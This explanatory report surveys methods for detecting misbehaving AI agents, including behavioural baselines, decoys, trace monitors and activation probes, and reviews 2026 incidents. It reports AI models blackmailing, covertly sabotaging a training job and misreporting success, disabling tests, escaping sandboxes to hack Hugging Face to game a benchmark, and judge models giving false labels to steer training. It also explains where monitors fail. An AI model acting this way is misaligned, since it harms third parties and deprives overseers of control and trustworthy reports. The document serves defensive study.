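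Switching to a new model can also disrupt a baseline. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector on 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models. The agents' memories held only ordinary facts such as meeting times and project deadlines, yet the detector flagged 41.2% of sessions. It was in effect flagging any agent that looked something up in its memory before sending a message, and some models did this much more often than others. A company that switched models could therefore see a surge in alerts without any change in misuse.

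One alternative is to compare an agent's actions with its task instead of its account's history. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a system that builds an intent graph at the start of each task and checks every tool call against it. The system also has a behavioural detector, which starts scoring only at the twentieth event. Because a typical task in the AgentDojo benchmark takes three to five calls, the researchers had to join 20 to 30 tasks into one session to test the detector. A short-lived agent could therefore finish its task, or misuse its access, before such a detector began scoring.

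*Hodoscope* (2026) compares groups of runs to find actions that are unusually common in one group. This would suit a company with many copies of an agent, since it needs no examples of misuse and no history for each account. A person then reviews the oddest behaviour and judges whether it is misuse.

Behaviour alone may not distinguish harmful software from harmless software. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how to find agents that staff run without permission, paired an agent with a harmless "behavioural twin". Both ran the same script with the same pattern of connections, but they contacted different remote services. A detector that ignored which service they contacted had to flag both or neither. *Detecting Shadow AI* argues that an agent's actions are by construction what its user asked for, so the question is whether the company authorised the tool. That test can find unapproved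 software, but it misses an approved agent that chooses to do something nobody asked for.

### How well do the detectors work?

Detectors do best on agents with a fixed routine. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) built a baseline from the order in which an agent normally calls its tools. One agent, which directed patients to hospital departments, normally looked up symptom keywords, analysed the patient's description and then chose a department. TraceAegis arranged the tools into levels based on past runs, divided each run into short units and derived conditions that each unit had to meet. It flagged a new run if the tools came in an unfamiliar order or if the content didn't fit, such as when the agent sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

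The researchers generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for the hospital agent, and the same numbers for an agent that handled purchase requests. With DeepSeek-V3 as the underlying model, the system caught 96.3% of the abnormal runs for the hospital agent and 93.3% for the purchasing agent. The published scores imply false positive rates (the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged) of about 3% and 7%. With Gemma-3-27B instead, the implied rate for the hospital agent was about 36%.

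Liu and colleagues also tried the system at a technology company, on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. It caught 132 of 140 planted departures from the agent's usual sequence of steps. In one, the agent wrote its report before running the test the report was supposed to describe. The email-and-files agent has no fixed sequence, so a company should not expect similar results for it.

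*StepShield* (2026) compares ways of spotting rogue agents. A language model acting as judge caught 95.4% of them and wrongly flagged 5.6% of harmless runs. Fixed pattern rules caught 86% but wrongly flagged 78% of harmless runs, too many for practical use.

A detector that scores well in tests can still raise many false alarms when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines a detector that ranks a random hijacked run above a random harmless one about 88% of the time. With its threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, the detector would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one if 2% of runs were attacks. If 0.1% were attacks, only 0.4% of its alerts would be real.

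The result also depended on which harmless runs the researchers included. At the 2% attack rate, 11.7% of alerts were real when all the harmless runs were easy, but only 3.9% when all were difficult. A vendor's figure for false alarms is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what harmless activity the vendor tested.

Most unusual behaviour is not misuse. *OpenClawBench* (2026) collected runs by six open-weight models on a standard test of tool use, and 14.8% were labelled anomalous. The labels cover problems with the reliability of the process as well as harm. The paper's detector flagged 18.2% of runs, and the researchers warn that using it to block agents automatically could stop legitimate work.

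An agent, or a person directing one, can spread misuse over many sessions so that each looks innocent. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) compared a model that read the full log of all sessions with one that judged each session alone. The full-log model caught 5 of the 12 scenarios that the single-session model had missed. But it also missed 6 that the single-session model had caught, because the suspicious steps were a small part of a long record of authorised work.

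### What Microsoft's products flag

According to Microsoft's documentation, its identity system, Entra, builds a baseline for each agent. It flags an agent that opens resources it doesn't usually use, signs in much more often than normal, or tries and fails to access something it isn't authorized to use. It also flags an agent that signs in on behalf of a user already rated as risky. These detections all run offline rather than at sign-in, and the documentation doesn't cover how well they work. Administrators can set a rule that blocks agents with a high risk rating.

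Microsoft Purview has a separate set of indicators for agents, which is still in preview. The indicators cover risky prompts, responses that contain sensitive information, access to sensitive files, visits to risky websites and the use of tools with sensitive information.

Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls* also describes a function that scans emails and Teams messages between agents and people for threats, harassment and sensitive information. It is meant to catch messages like an open threat to Johnson, but a classifier would find much less evidence of a threat in Sonnet 3.6's polite version.

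Microsoft says that administrators have to add agents to both the insider-risk and the message-scanning policies, because agents don't inherit coverage from broader policies. Insider-risk scoring also starts only after a triggering event, such as sending data out of the company. If nobody adds the email-and-files agent to the policies, the company could receive no insider-risk alert when the agent leaks the salary table.

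### Scanning what leaves

Data-loss prevention software scans outgoing emails, uploads and shared files for signs of confidential material, such as card-number patterns, words like "confidential" and sensitivity labels. It can then block the message or alert someone.

The software works only where a company installs and connects it. In Microsoft's insider-risk system, the indicator for severe data-loss alerts covers email and two file-storage services, but not Teams chats or conversations with the Copilot assistant. An agent that quoted a board paper to a junior analyst in a chat would not trigger it.

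Patterns also miss context. Park, Kim and Shim (2026) note in *PolicyGuard* that a string in the format of an access key might be a live key or a placeholder from a manual. They used a language model, guided by a 106-line policy in plain English, to classify what programmers send to coding agents. On 927 test prompts, the model stopped 96.5% of those with sensitive content or attempted manipulation and wrongly blocked 3.0% of the harmless ones. With the same policy, Llama 3.1 8B stopped only 64.1% and wrongly blocked 14.7%.

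Paraphrase is a more serious weakness. Suppose the salary table lists a manager's pay as 61,400. An agent that writes "a little over sixty thousand" has leaked the figure, but a search for 61,400 finds nothing. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) tested several ways of scanning a model's output for leaked credentials. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, searching for exact text scored 0.73 and comparing meanings scored 0.90, with false positive rates of 8% and 9%. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested 126 scenarios where agents disguised the data, and scanning the output alone scored 0.518, barely better than chance.

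The information-flow labels described earlier do better against paraphrase, but neither method does much about a threat that mentions only the recipient's own secret.

### Decoys

A decoy is a fake credential, file or record with no legitimate use, so any use of it signals misuse. *PHANTOM* (2026) lists fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials as early kinds of decoy. Companies have stored fake passwords alongside real ones, so that an attempt to sign in with a fake one reveals that someone has stolen the password database.

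This idea is harder to apply to the email-and-files agent, because its job includes opening files. If it opens a fake merger plan while sorting a folder, it has done nothing wrong. The company would have to wait for a stronger signal, such as the agent sending the plan to someone or trying a fake password it had found. The company could also plant an embarrassing secret about a fictional employee and watch whether the agent tries to use it, but there appears to be no published test of this on working agents.

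Ghifiardi tested decoys against AI agents trying to steal records from a mock web service. In the first trial, the researcher deliberately exposed the service's real access key on one page and placed decoys elsewhere. The agent took the real key and exported the records. It ignored every decoy because it had no reason to explore once it had the key.

The second trial compared three versions of the service, with 20 sessions each:

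| Version of the service | Agent stole the records | System cut off the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The page reveals the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The page is gone | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The page reveals a fake key that triggers an alert | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the real key prevented the theft. The decoy added no measurable protection beyond that, but it let the system identify the agent and block it for 15 minutes. The comparison also suggests that decoys should be placed where an agent will look for something it needs. For the email-and-files agent, that might be an old message about access to the payroll system.

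In a later trial with several agents, a legitimate agent also used the fake key. Its instructions already contained the correct key, but it visited the page, used the key it found there instead, and lost its access. Another legitimate agent saw the fake key and didn't use it. Decoys rely on honest users never touching them, but an agent that uses anything that looks useful can trigger one by mistake. Ghifiardi therefore recommends responses that a company can reverse, such as a temporary block. All of these agents ran on small models, with 4 and 9.7 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

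Chauhan and Revankar give a simple formula for the chance of catching an agent that picks a credential at random. If there are *m* real credentials and *k* decoys, and the detector misses a share *β* of the decoys used, then

Pr(detection) = *k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*).

With 2 real passwords, 8 decoys and a detector that misses 5% of decoy uses, the chance of catching an agent that tries one password at random is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. But if the agent can tell which passwords are real, the chance can fall to almost nothing. This is a particular concern with an insider, which may have used the real ones for months.

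Agents can also recognise decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers let attacking agents skip any computer they suspected was a trap. A model that often notices when it is being tested may, for similar reasons, recognise that a password was planted.

A planted document can also set off an alarm outside the company. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) describes putting hidden markers in documents, which an AI provider checks for before its model processes the text. In tests, the check raised no false alarms. It could catch an insider, human or AI, who uploads marked company files to an outside AI service, but only if that service has agreed to run the check.

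### Why most alerts are false

The base rate is how common misuse is before any detector looks for it. If misuse occurs in a share *π* of sessions, and a detector has a detection rate *d* and a false positive rate *f*, the share of alerts that are real is

*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses this formula to judge monitors of AI agents. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions and ten involve misuse. Nobody knows the true rate, so ten is only an illustration. A detector that catches 90% of misuse finds nine. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless sessions, so fewer than 1% of its alerts point to actual misuse. Reviewing all the alerts at five minutes each would take about 84 hours.

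A false positive rate of 0.1% is also optimistic. Applied to the same million sessions, the published rates would give these results:

| Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 |
| Liu and colleagues, hospital agent with DeepSeek-V3 | 96.3% | about 3.3% | 9 or 10 | about 33,000 |
| *StepShield*, language model as judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 9 or 10 | 56,000 |
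| *StepShield*, pattern rules | 86% | 78% | 8 or 9 | 780,000 |

*StepShield* calculates that 60% of its judge's alerts would be real, and calls this estimate realistic. But the calculation assumes that 8.1% of runs are rogue, a rate so high that a company facing it should probably stop using its agents. If rogue runs were rarer, a smaller share of the alerts would be real.

A detector's false positive rate can also be much higher per session than per tool call. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless tool calls could flag about 2% of harmless sessions with 20 calls each, or 20,000 in a million. False alarms tend to cluster in the same sessions, which lowers the number somewhat. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) set a detector to a nominal 5% false alarm rate per call. If the errors had been independent, about 69% of episodes would have had at least one flag, but the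 actual figure was 59%.

A second check on the flagged sessions can remove most of the false alerts. Suppose another program reads the messages in those sessions, catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases. It would keep about 8 of the 9 true alerts and only 10 of the 1,000 false ones. Almost half of the remaining alerts would be real, and a person could review them all in an afternoon.

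Human reviewers may be a much weaker check than this. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), people flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 honest ones.

The calculation also assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Suppose an audit requires the agent to open thousands of unfamiliar files and email them to an outside accountant. The baseline flags the volume and the message reader flags the confidential attachments, because neither has any record of the audit. If half of the 1,000 false alerts were like this, about 500 would remain after the second check, and fewer than 2% of all remaining alerts would be real.

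Shared blind spots can also hide misuse completely. A company might run both checks on every session and investigate anything that either one flagged. If their mistakes were unrelated, the two checks would together miss only 1% of misuse, but they would raise about 11,000 false alerts. But if the agent paraphrases one salary in a short email to a regular contact, a baseline that counts emails and a scanner that looks for exact figures will both miss it. Adding more detectors of the same kinds wouldn't help. A label that recorded where the figure came from could catch that email, because the label doesn't depend on how many emails the agent sends or how it words them.

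## Can an agent's reasoning or internal activity give earlier warning?

An agent's reasoning trace and the model's internal activity can reveal what the agent is about to do, while an activity log records only what it has already done. Developers now monitor both the reasoning and the internal activity of their own agents, but they have published little about how much misuse this catches. In the most detailed test of an internal signal, the warning came only just before the leak. Monitors can also fail, and some monitoring models have returned verdicts that contradicted their own reasoning.

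### How a second model reads the trace

A trace monitor is a language model that reads another model's work. For example, when the email-and-files agent is about to send a message, the scaffolding holds it and gives the monitor the agent's task, recent tool calls, reasoning trace and draft. The monitor scores how likely it is that the agent is breaking a rule. If the score is below the company's threshold, the message goes out. Otherwise, the message waits for a person or a stronger model to review it.

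A reasoning trace helps most when the message looks innocent. Claude Sonnet 3.6's veiled threat to Kyle Johnson could pass as a polite email, but the model's reasoning showed that it had chosen to threaten him. A monitor that could read the trace would not have had to guess what the email meant.

A trace can also reveal a plan some time before the agent carries it out. In one of the 2026 simulations by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to a training experiment, and the project lead overruled the objection. Gemini reasoned that cancelling the training job would alert the team and concluded, "The key, then, is to intervene subtly." It tampered with the job so that the experiment would have no effect, then reported success. It admitted the change only when the lead asked direct questions before release. A monitor reading the trace could have raised the alarm before the job started.

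The monitor also needs to see the agent's actions. When GPT-5.5 deleted the record of Marcus's $35,000 payment, it never wrote that it was helping to conceal fraud, so the deletion itself was the evidence. A monitor that read only the reasoning might even have been reassured by some of the agents described in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which examines 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Those agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them.

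Checking each action before it runs adds delay and cost. The alternative is offline monitoring, which reviews transcripts afterwards. This can't prevent the first leak, but it may prevent a repeat.

### What developers have found in their own agents

Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have published information about offline monitoring of their internal agents, according to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from a research organisation that studies AI governance. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists what Anthropic's monitoring found:

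| Behaviour | Share of completions (single model outputs) |
|---|---|
| Getting around restrictions | Under 0.01% |
| Escalating permissions with subagents (helper agents) | Under 0.01% |
| Clear dishonesty | Under 0.0002% |
| Unauthorised data transfer | Under 0.0002% |

The monitoring found no overtly malicious actions and no long-term strategic deception. Fewer than two in a million completions were unauthorised data transfers, so the base-rate problem fully applies.

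These figures include only what the monitor noticed, so the true rates could be higher. They are also rates per completion, and one session can contain hundreds of completions. In the study of 8,600 coding sessions, about 2% of sessions contained severe cases of misrepresented success, and a similar share contained severe cases of evading a monitor. The two sets of figures cover different behaviour and different agents, but the gap between them is a reason not to read "under 0.01%" as the chance that something goes wrong in a day's work.

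The share of misuse that these monitors catch is harder to establish. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attack transcripts. But GovAI points out that later filters can discard a flagged transcript, and Anthropic does not report how many flagged transcripts reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. If employees notice only obvious misbehaviour, this result is weak evidence that the monitor catches subtle cases. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of outputs they monitor and the share of synthetic attacks that the monitor sends to human review.

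OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with probes of the model's internal activity, followed by a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic.

Offline monitoring can be very slow. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them with an AI-driven search of roughly 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic (2026) later explained that the search had missed a set of relevant transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing material for an outside evaluator. These contained a fourth incident, from January. The title of The Next Web's article, *Anthropic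 scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, gives a much larger figure for the transcripts scanned to find all four. Anthropic discovered the January incident about seven months after it happened, even though it had the transcript throughout.

In its system card for the model Astra, quoted in the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI calls the model's underlying alignment the main way to avoid harm in large-scale external use and adds, "There is no substitute for this." OpenAI says monitoring is valuable mainly because it makes misbehaviour more visible.

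### How much do traces reveal?

Traces can be incomplete and agents can evade monitors, so a clean trace is weaker evidence of good behavior than an incriminating trace is of misconduct. Training can also make traces less informative.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) measured this in models trained with a reward that gave them credit for the wrong thing. The models learned to cheat in at least 59% of cases on coding tasks and at least 93% on two other kinds of task, compared with an average of 5% for comparison models. The researchers then used monitors to look for the cheating in the traces.

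They scored the monitors with g-mean², which conventionally means the share of bad cases caught multiplied by the share of harmless cases passed. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. The highest score for any model on any task was 0.34.

On the coding tasks, the score depended on what remained in the trace. Some traces still contained a draft of the solution, which a stronger monitor could check against the question. Others had shrunk to short phrases with almost no information the monitor could use. The researchers deliberately caused the cheating, and it involved no secrets or threats, so 0.34 is not an estimate for a commercial agent with access to email. But a company can't assume that a monitor that works on one model will work on its successor. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that this is already a problem with released models, and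 that OpenAI plays down how much monitorability has been lost.

### Activation probes

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Each layer of the model produces a new list for each token. An activation probe is a simple classifier that reads one of these lists and computes a score:

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds *b* to get the score *s*. To train it, researchers collect examples with known outcomes, such as outputs that did or didn't leak a secret, and fit the weights so that the leaks score higher. An alarm sounds when *s* exceeds a threshold.

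A probe adds very little computation because the model has already produced the activations. It can also produce a score before the model writes anything.

AI companies already use probes for other purposes. *AI safety at the frontier* (2026), a digest of recent papers, describes systems at Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which a probe screens traffic and passes suspicious cases to a language model. Both are meant to detect people misusing a model, for example to develop weapons or attack computers, rather than a model misbehaving by itself. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, comes closer to that problem, reporting an internal signal that accompanies cheating on tasks and probes that detect it in real time.

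### Can a probe tell when an agent will give in?

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, an October 2026 paper by the independent researcher Leonidas Raghav, applies probes to a leak. Two agents share a mock workspace and a team channel. The target agent must read a configuration file and write a short status report. Its operator has told it never to share one value in the file, such as an access token. The other agent, the peer, can't open the file, so it openly asks for the value, as a colleague would, for up to 20 rounds.

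In one episode, the target refused to give the peer the token for four rounds because the target's operator had forbidden sharing it. The peer then presented the request as a routine handoff between agents, and the target posted the token. This is manipulation rather than agentic misalignment, although the peer hid no instructions.

Raghav wrote six scenarios, each with a different kind of secret, and used two open-weight models as targets. Qwen3-32B ran with its written reasoning switched off, while gpt-oss-20b reasoned privately before each output. Models from the DeepSeek-V4 family played the peer. Qwen leaked the secret in 66 of 152 development episodes, and gpt-oss in 146 of 238. Neither model leaked in control episodes, where the peer never asked for the secret.

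The main probe reads the target's activations at the last token of its input, before the target writes anything. A second probe, used only for gpt-oss, reads activations while the model reasons. Raghav compared the probes with two detectors that read text: Jev, a commercial monitor with no training on these episodes, and a basic classifier that looks only at which words appear and was trained on the same labelled examples as the probe.

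The table gives the chance that each detector ranks a positive case above a negative one from the same scenario and round, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A "call" is one request to the model, which ends in a reply or a tool call.

| Question | Detector | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will this call leak? | Main probe | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Will this call leak? | Reasoning probe | – | 0.93 |
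| Will this call leak? | Word classifier | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Will this call leak? | Jev | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Will the next call leak? | Main probe | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Will it leak this round or next? | Main probe | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Will it ever leak? | Main probe | 0.53 | 0.61 |

These are development results, each from a scenario left out of the detector's training. On separate test episodes, the main probe scored 0.98 for Qwen and 0.82 for gpt-oss. The reasoning probe scored 0.91 for gpt-oss. Raghav set the alarm thresholds so that 5% of calls in the development control episodes would trigger them. On the Qwen test episodes, the main probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls (82%), while Jev caught 10 (26%) at a similar rate of false alarms. The reasoning probe caught 14 of 26 leaking calls by gpt-oss.

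The probe's warning comes very late. It could barely predict which Qwen episodes would end in a leak, and it was much less accurate even one call before the leak than at the leaking call itself. Software could block that call, but a person would have no time to step in unless the system held it for review.

False alarms are also a problem. In the Qwen test, only 24% of the calls the probe flagged were real leaks. About 2% of all calls in the test leaked, which is probably far more than in an ordinary office. Reviewing flagged calls might be practical, but stopping the agent at every flag would have halted most of the episodes in which it never leaked. With a stricter threshold that halted about one harmless episode in 20, the probe caught only 10 of 38 leaking episodes. Requiring a text detector to flag the same calls didn't help, because this discarded leaks the probe had caught.

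The probe also responds more to disclosure than to rule-breaking. When Qwen shared the value immediately after reading it, at least 97% of disclosures crossed the threshold, whether or not the operator had allowed them. Later in an episode, 61% of forbidden disclosures crossed it, compared with 33% of permitted ones. A similar probe on the email-and-files agent might therefore flag the agent for sending the salary table to the finance director, who is entitled to it.

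Reading activations added little beyond training on labelled examples. The word classifier came close to the probe on both models, and on the Qwen test episodes the difference (0.96 against 0.98) was within the margin of error. Jev did badly because it had not been trained on labelled examples. Giving it gpt-oss's private reasoning raised its score only to 0.60.

The experiment was also narrow. All six scenarios followed one template, and the secrets were exact strings that an ordinary output filter would have caught. Raghav did not test paraphrased secrets, where a probe would be most useful. Some of the gpt-oss leaks may have been careless copying, because the peer in those runs asked for a whole block of settings that contained the secret.

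### The "desperate" signal before blackmail

Anthropic has found an internal signal linked to coercion. In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They then fed the stories back into the model and identified the pattern of activations characteristic of each emotion. Anthropic stresses that these patterns are not evidence that the model feels anything.

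The researchers then ran the blackmail scenario on an early, unreleased version of the model. The "desperate" pattern first activated when the model read other people's desperate emails, such as the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep quiet about his affair. It activated again as the model worked out its response, and spiked as the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and chose blackmail. It returned to normal when the model went back to routine emails.

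The researchers artificially strengthened the pattern to test whether it contributed to the blackmail. This early version of the model blackmailed in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Strengthening "desperate" raised that rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. A moderate increase in "anger" also raised it, but with a large increase, the model leaked the affair to the whole company instead of using it as a threat.

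A related experiment gave the model programming tasks with impossible requirements. Strengthening the "desperate" representation made it cheat more, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. In those cases, a monitor that read only the written reasoning would have missed the signs of pressure in the activations.

Anthropic suggests examining a model's outputs more closely when such patterns spike. Because desperation can arise in many situations, this might catch misconduct nobody had thought to list. But the pattern also responds to other people's distress. An agent that reads every mailbox in a company would read many desperate emails, so an alarm would have to distinguish the agent's own response from what it was reading. This is still a proposal, and the experiments measured how the pattern affects blackmail, not how reliably the pattern would predict it.

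### When the monitor returns a wrong verdict

A language model used as a monitor can misbehave too. Lynch and colleagues gave judge models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds. Some instructions concerned experiments meant to distress AI models, and others surveillance of citizens. The judges had to label each transcript "compliant" or "non-compliant" with the instructions, and the correct label was always "non-compliant".

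The judge's prompt also explained that transcripts with that label would help train future models not to behave this way. Claude Mythos Preview then gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. In one, it reasoned that "a literal answer would be NON-COMPLIANT", considered what the label would do to future models, and answered "compliant". Four other Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 83% of calls. The researchers varied the prompt to find out why:

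| Prompt for Claude Mythos Preview | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| "Non-compliant" label discourages refusals in future models | 85.6% |
| "Compliant" label is the one used as a negative example | 16.7% |
| No stated consequence | 27.8% |
| Original consequence, with a tighter definition of compliance | 6.7% |
| Original consequence and definition, with an option to decline | 4.4% |

Because the transcripts and the correct answer stayed the same, the stated use of the label accounted for much of the difference. The tighter definition closed a loophole by counting even ethical refusals as non-compliance.

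The results in the last two rows are worse than they look. With the tighter definition, Mythos Preview gave no usable label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it refused to choose, and gave the correct label in only about 18%. With the option to decline, no Claude judge ever gave the correct label. Declining is more honest than giving a false label, and Anthropic's constitution permits it. But if a company's software treats a missing verdict as "no problem found", declining has the same effect as a false label.

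The problem also appeared in longer tasks, where an auditing agent tested another model over many steps and then labeled what it had done. Under the original consequence, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all 10 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7 of 10, and GPT-5.4 in none. With the consequence reversed, none of the 30 runs produced a wrong label.

Models from other developers gave the wrong label in 1% to 14% of calls in the main experiment. Lynch and colleagues warn against concluding that those models are more reliable judges, because they chose transcripts about topics Claude models often treat as morally important and didn't look as hard for topics that might sway the others. They also caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it chose a label, and that a judge can guess the purpose of its labels even when the prompt doesn't state it. They consider the robust result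 to be how each model's labeling changed when only the stated consequence changed.

None of these judges was looking for threats or leaked files. The findings are most relevant where a monitor might approve of what the agent did, such as reporting falsified safety records to a regulator without authorisation. A monitor built on the same model as the agent could also judge the report to be right and fail to flag it. A company can reduce this risk by leaving the consequences of a flag out of the monitor's prompt, defining the forbidden act precisely, and sending a person every case in which the monitor gives no verdict.

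### Who can use these signals?

| Signal | Developer, for its own agents | Customer of a closed model | Company running an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full reasoning trace | Yes | Often not | Yes |
| Internal activity | Yes | No | Yes |

Outsiders may need special permission to read a closed model's full reasoning. When METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, OpenAI gave it access to the raw reasoning under a confidentiality agreement. A company that rents a model for an agent that handles its email and files may therefore have to rely on the developer's monitoring, which doesn't account for the company's rules about who may read the salary table.

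Such a company could still train a word classifier like Raghav's, because the classifier's only input is the text the agent receives. Training it would require labelled examples of the company's agent leaking, which the company could produce with fake secrets in a mock workspace. It is not yet known whether a classifier trained this way would work on the varied requests of a real office.

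## Why were warnings missed in the 2026 incidents, and what should follow an alert?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI staff had seen three warnings before the main intrusion, but the tests either continued or soon restarted. Anthropic had no warning and found its incidents only by searching old transcripts. Better monitoring would probably have helped both companies, but OpenAI's staff also needed clear rules about when to stop an agent.

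### What the OpenAI agents could reach and what they took

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them a shared credential for an internal store of software packages.

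This access was much narrower than the email-and-files agent's. But the store could contact the outside world, and the agents exploited flaws in it to get online. They found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and used them, along with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to break into the company. They obtained more credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

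OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so the agents ran without the filters that block dangerous cyber requests, the standing instructions that customers' agents receive, and the second model that reviews risky actions. Most of the activity came from a research model, never meant for release, that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would do the same.

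The agents broke in to cheat on the benchmark. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that stealing answers was a secondary motive. The agents had already worked out how to generate the secret codes they were supposed to capture. They mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would check how they had obtained each code. The scorer did not check this, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

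METR also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it as unethical and outside their task, which makes their participation agentic misalignment rather than error.

### The signals and the responses

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through the package store, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI's report describes none |
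| 27 June | A security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program checks a network for services it can connect to | Staff traced it to the ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After the store crashed, staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | Staff took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw; cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
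| 8–13 July | Agents got back online, built a new message board and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | None, because OpenAI did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an intruder had breached its systems | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether the breach affected its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual identity-related activity linked to the package store | Staff investigated, and began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
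| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials |

OpenAI missed the agents' activity between 8 and 19 July. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files sent by about 1,200 agents on the new board by 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. OpenAI already had monitors for reasoning traces, but it used them mainly on internal coding work rather than research tests.

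OpenAI's timeline also includes an earlier clue. On 6 July, hours after staff rebuilt the package store, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. Repeated attempts after a refusal are one signal that logs can show, but OpenAI does not say whether anyone noticed these at the time.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort security events, and that several signals together exposed the attack. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. The Decoder puts the delay between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery of its own role at a week or more, but the delay was almost eight weeks if counted from the late-May sighting.

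The earlier warnings were missed mostly because staff did not act on them. The 27 June alert was accurate, and staff correctly identified its source. They also found that the agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route through the network, neither of which was part of the test. OpenAI does not explain the advice to continue. Perhaps a port sweep seemed harmless once staff knew it came from a hacking test. But agents had gained administrator access to the store the day before the alert, and they kept it until 5 July.

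Staff responded much more strongly on 5 July, but they treated the problem mainly as a software flaw. They fixed the route the agents had used, and the agents found another within a day of restarting. Responders had seen the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders in charge of incident response had not learned why it mattered. If those leaders had known that agents in supposedly separate sandboxes were helping each other break out, they might have kept the tests closed for longer.

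On 19 July the delay was shorter, but in the hours between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. They also took control of the machine running their container.

### What the independent reviewers could assess

Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and the contents of the main message board. Their evidence suggests that joining the attack was normal behaviour for agents on the board. Of 533 agents active there before the attack began to grow rapidly, over 90% quickly joined. Agents often said that the group's research into cheating would be useful to everyone.

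Greenblatt (2026), one of the reviewers, adds in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were instead trying to fool the scorer. The agents made little effort to hide their plans in their reasoning traces, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone who relies on those traces.

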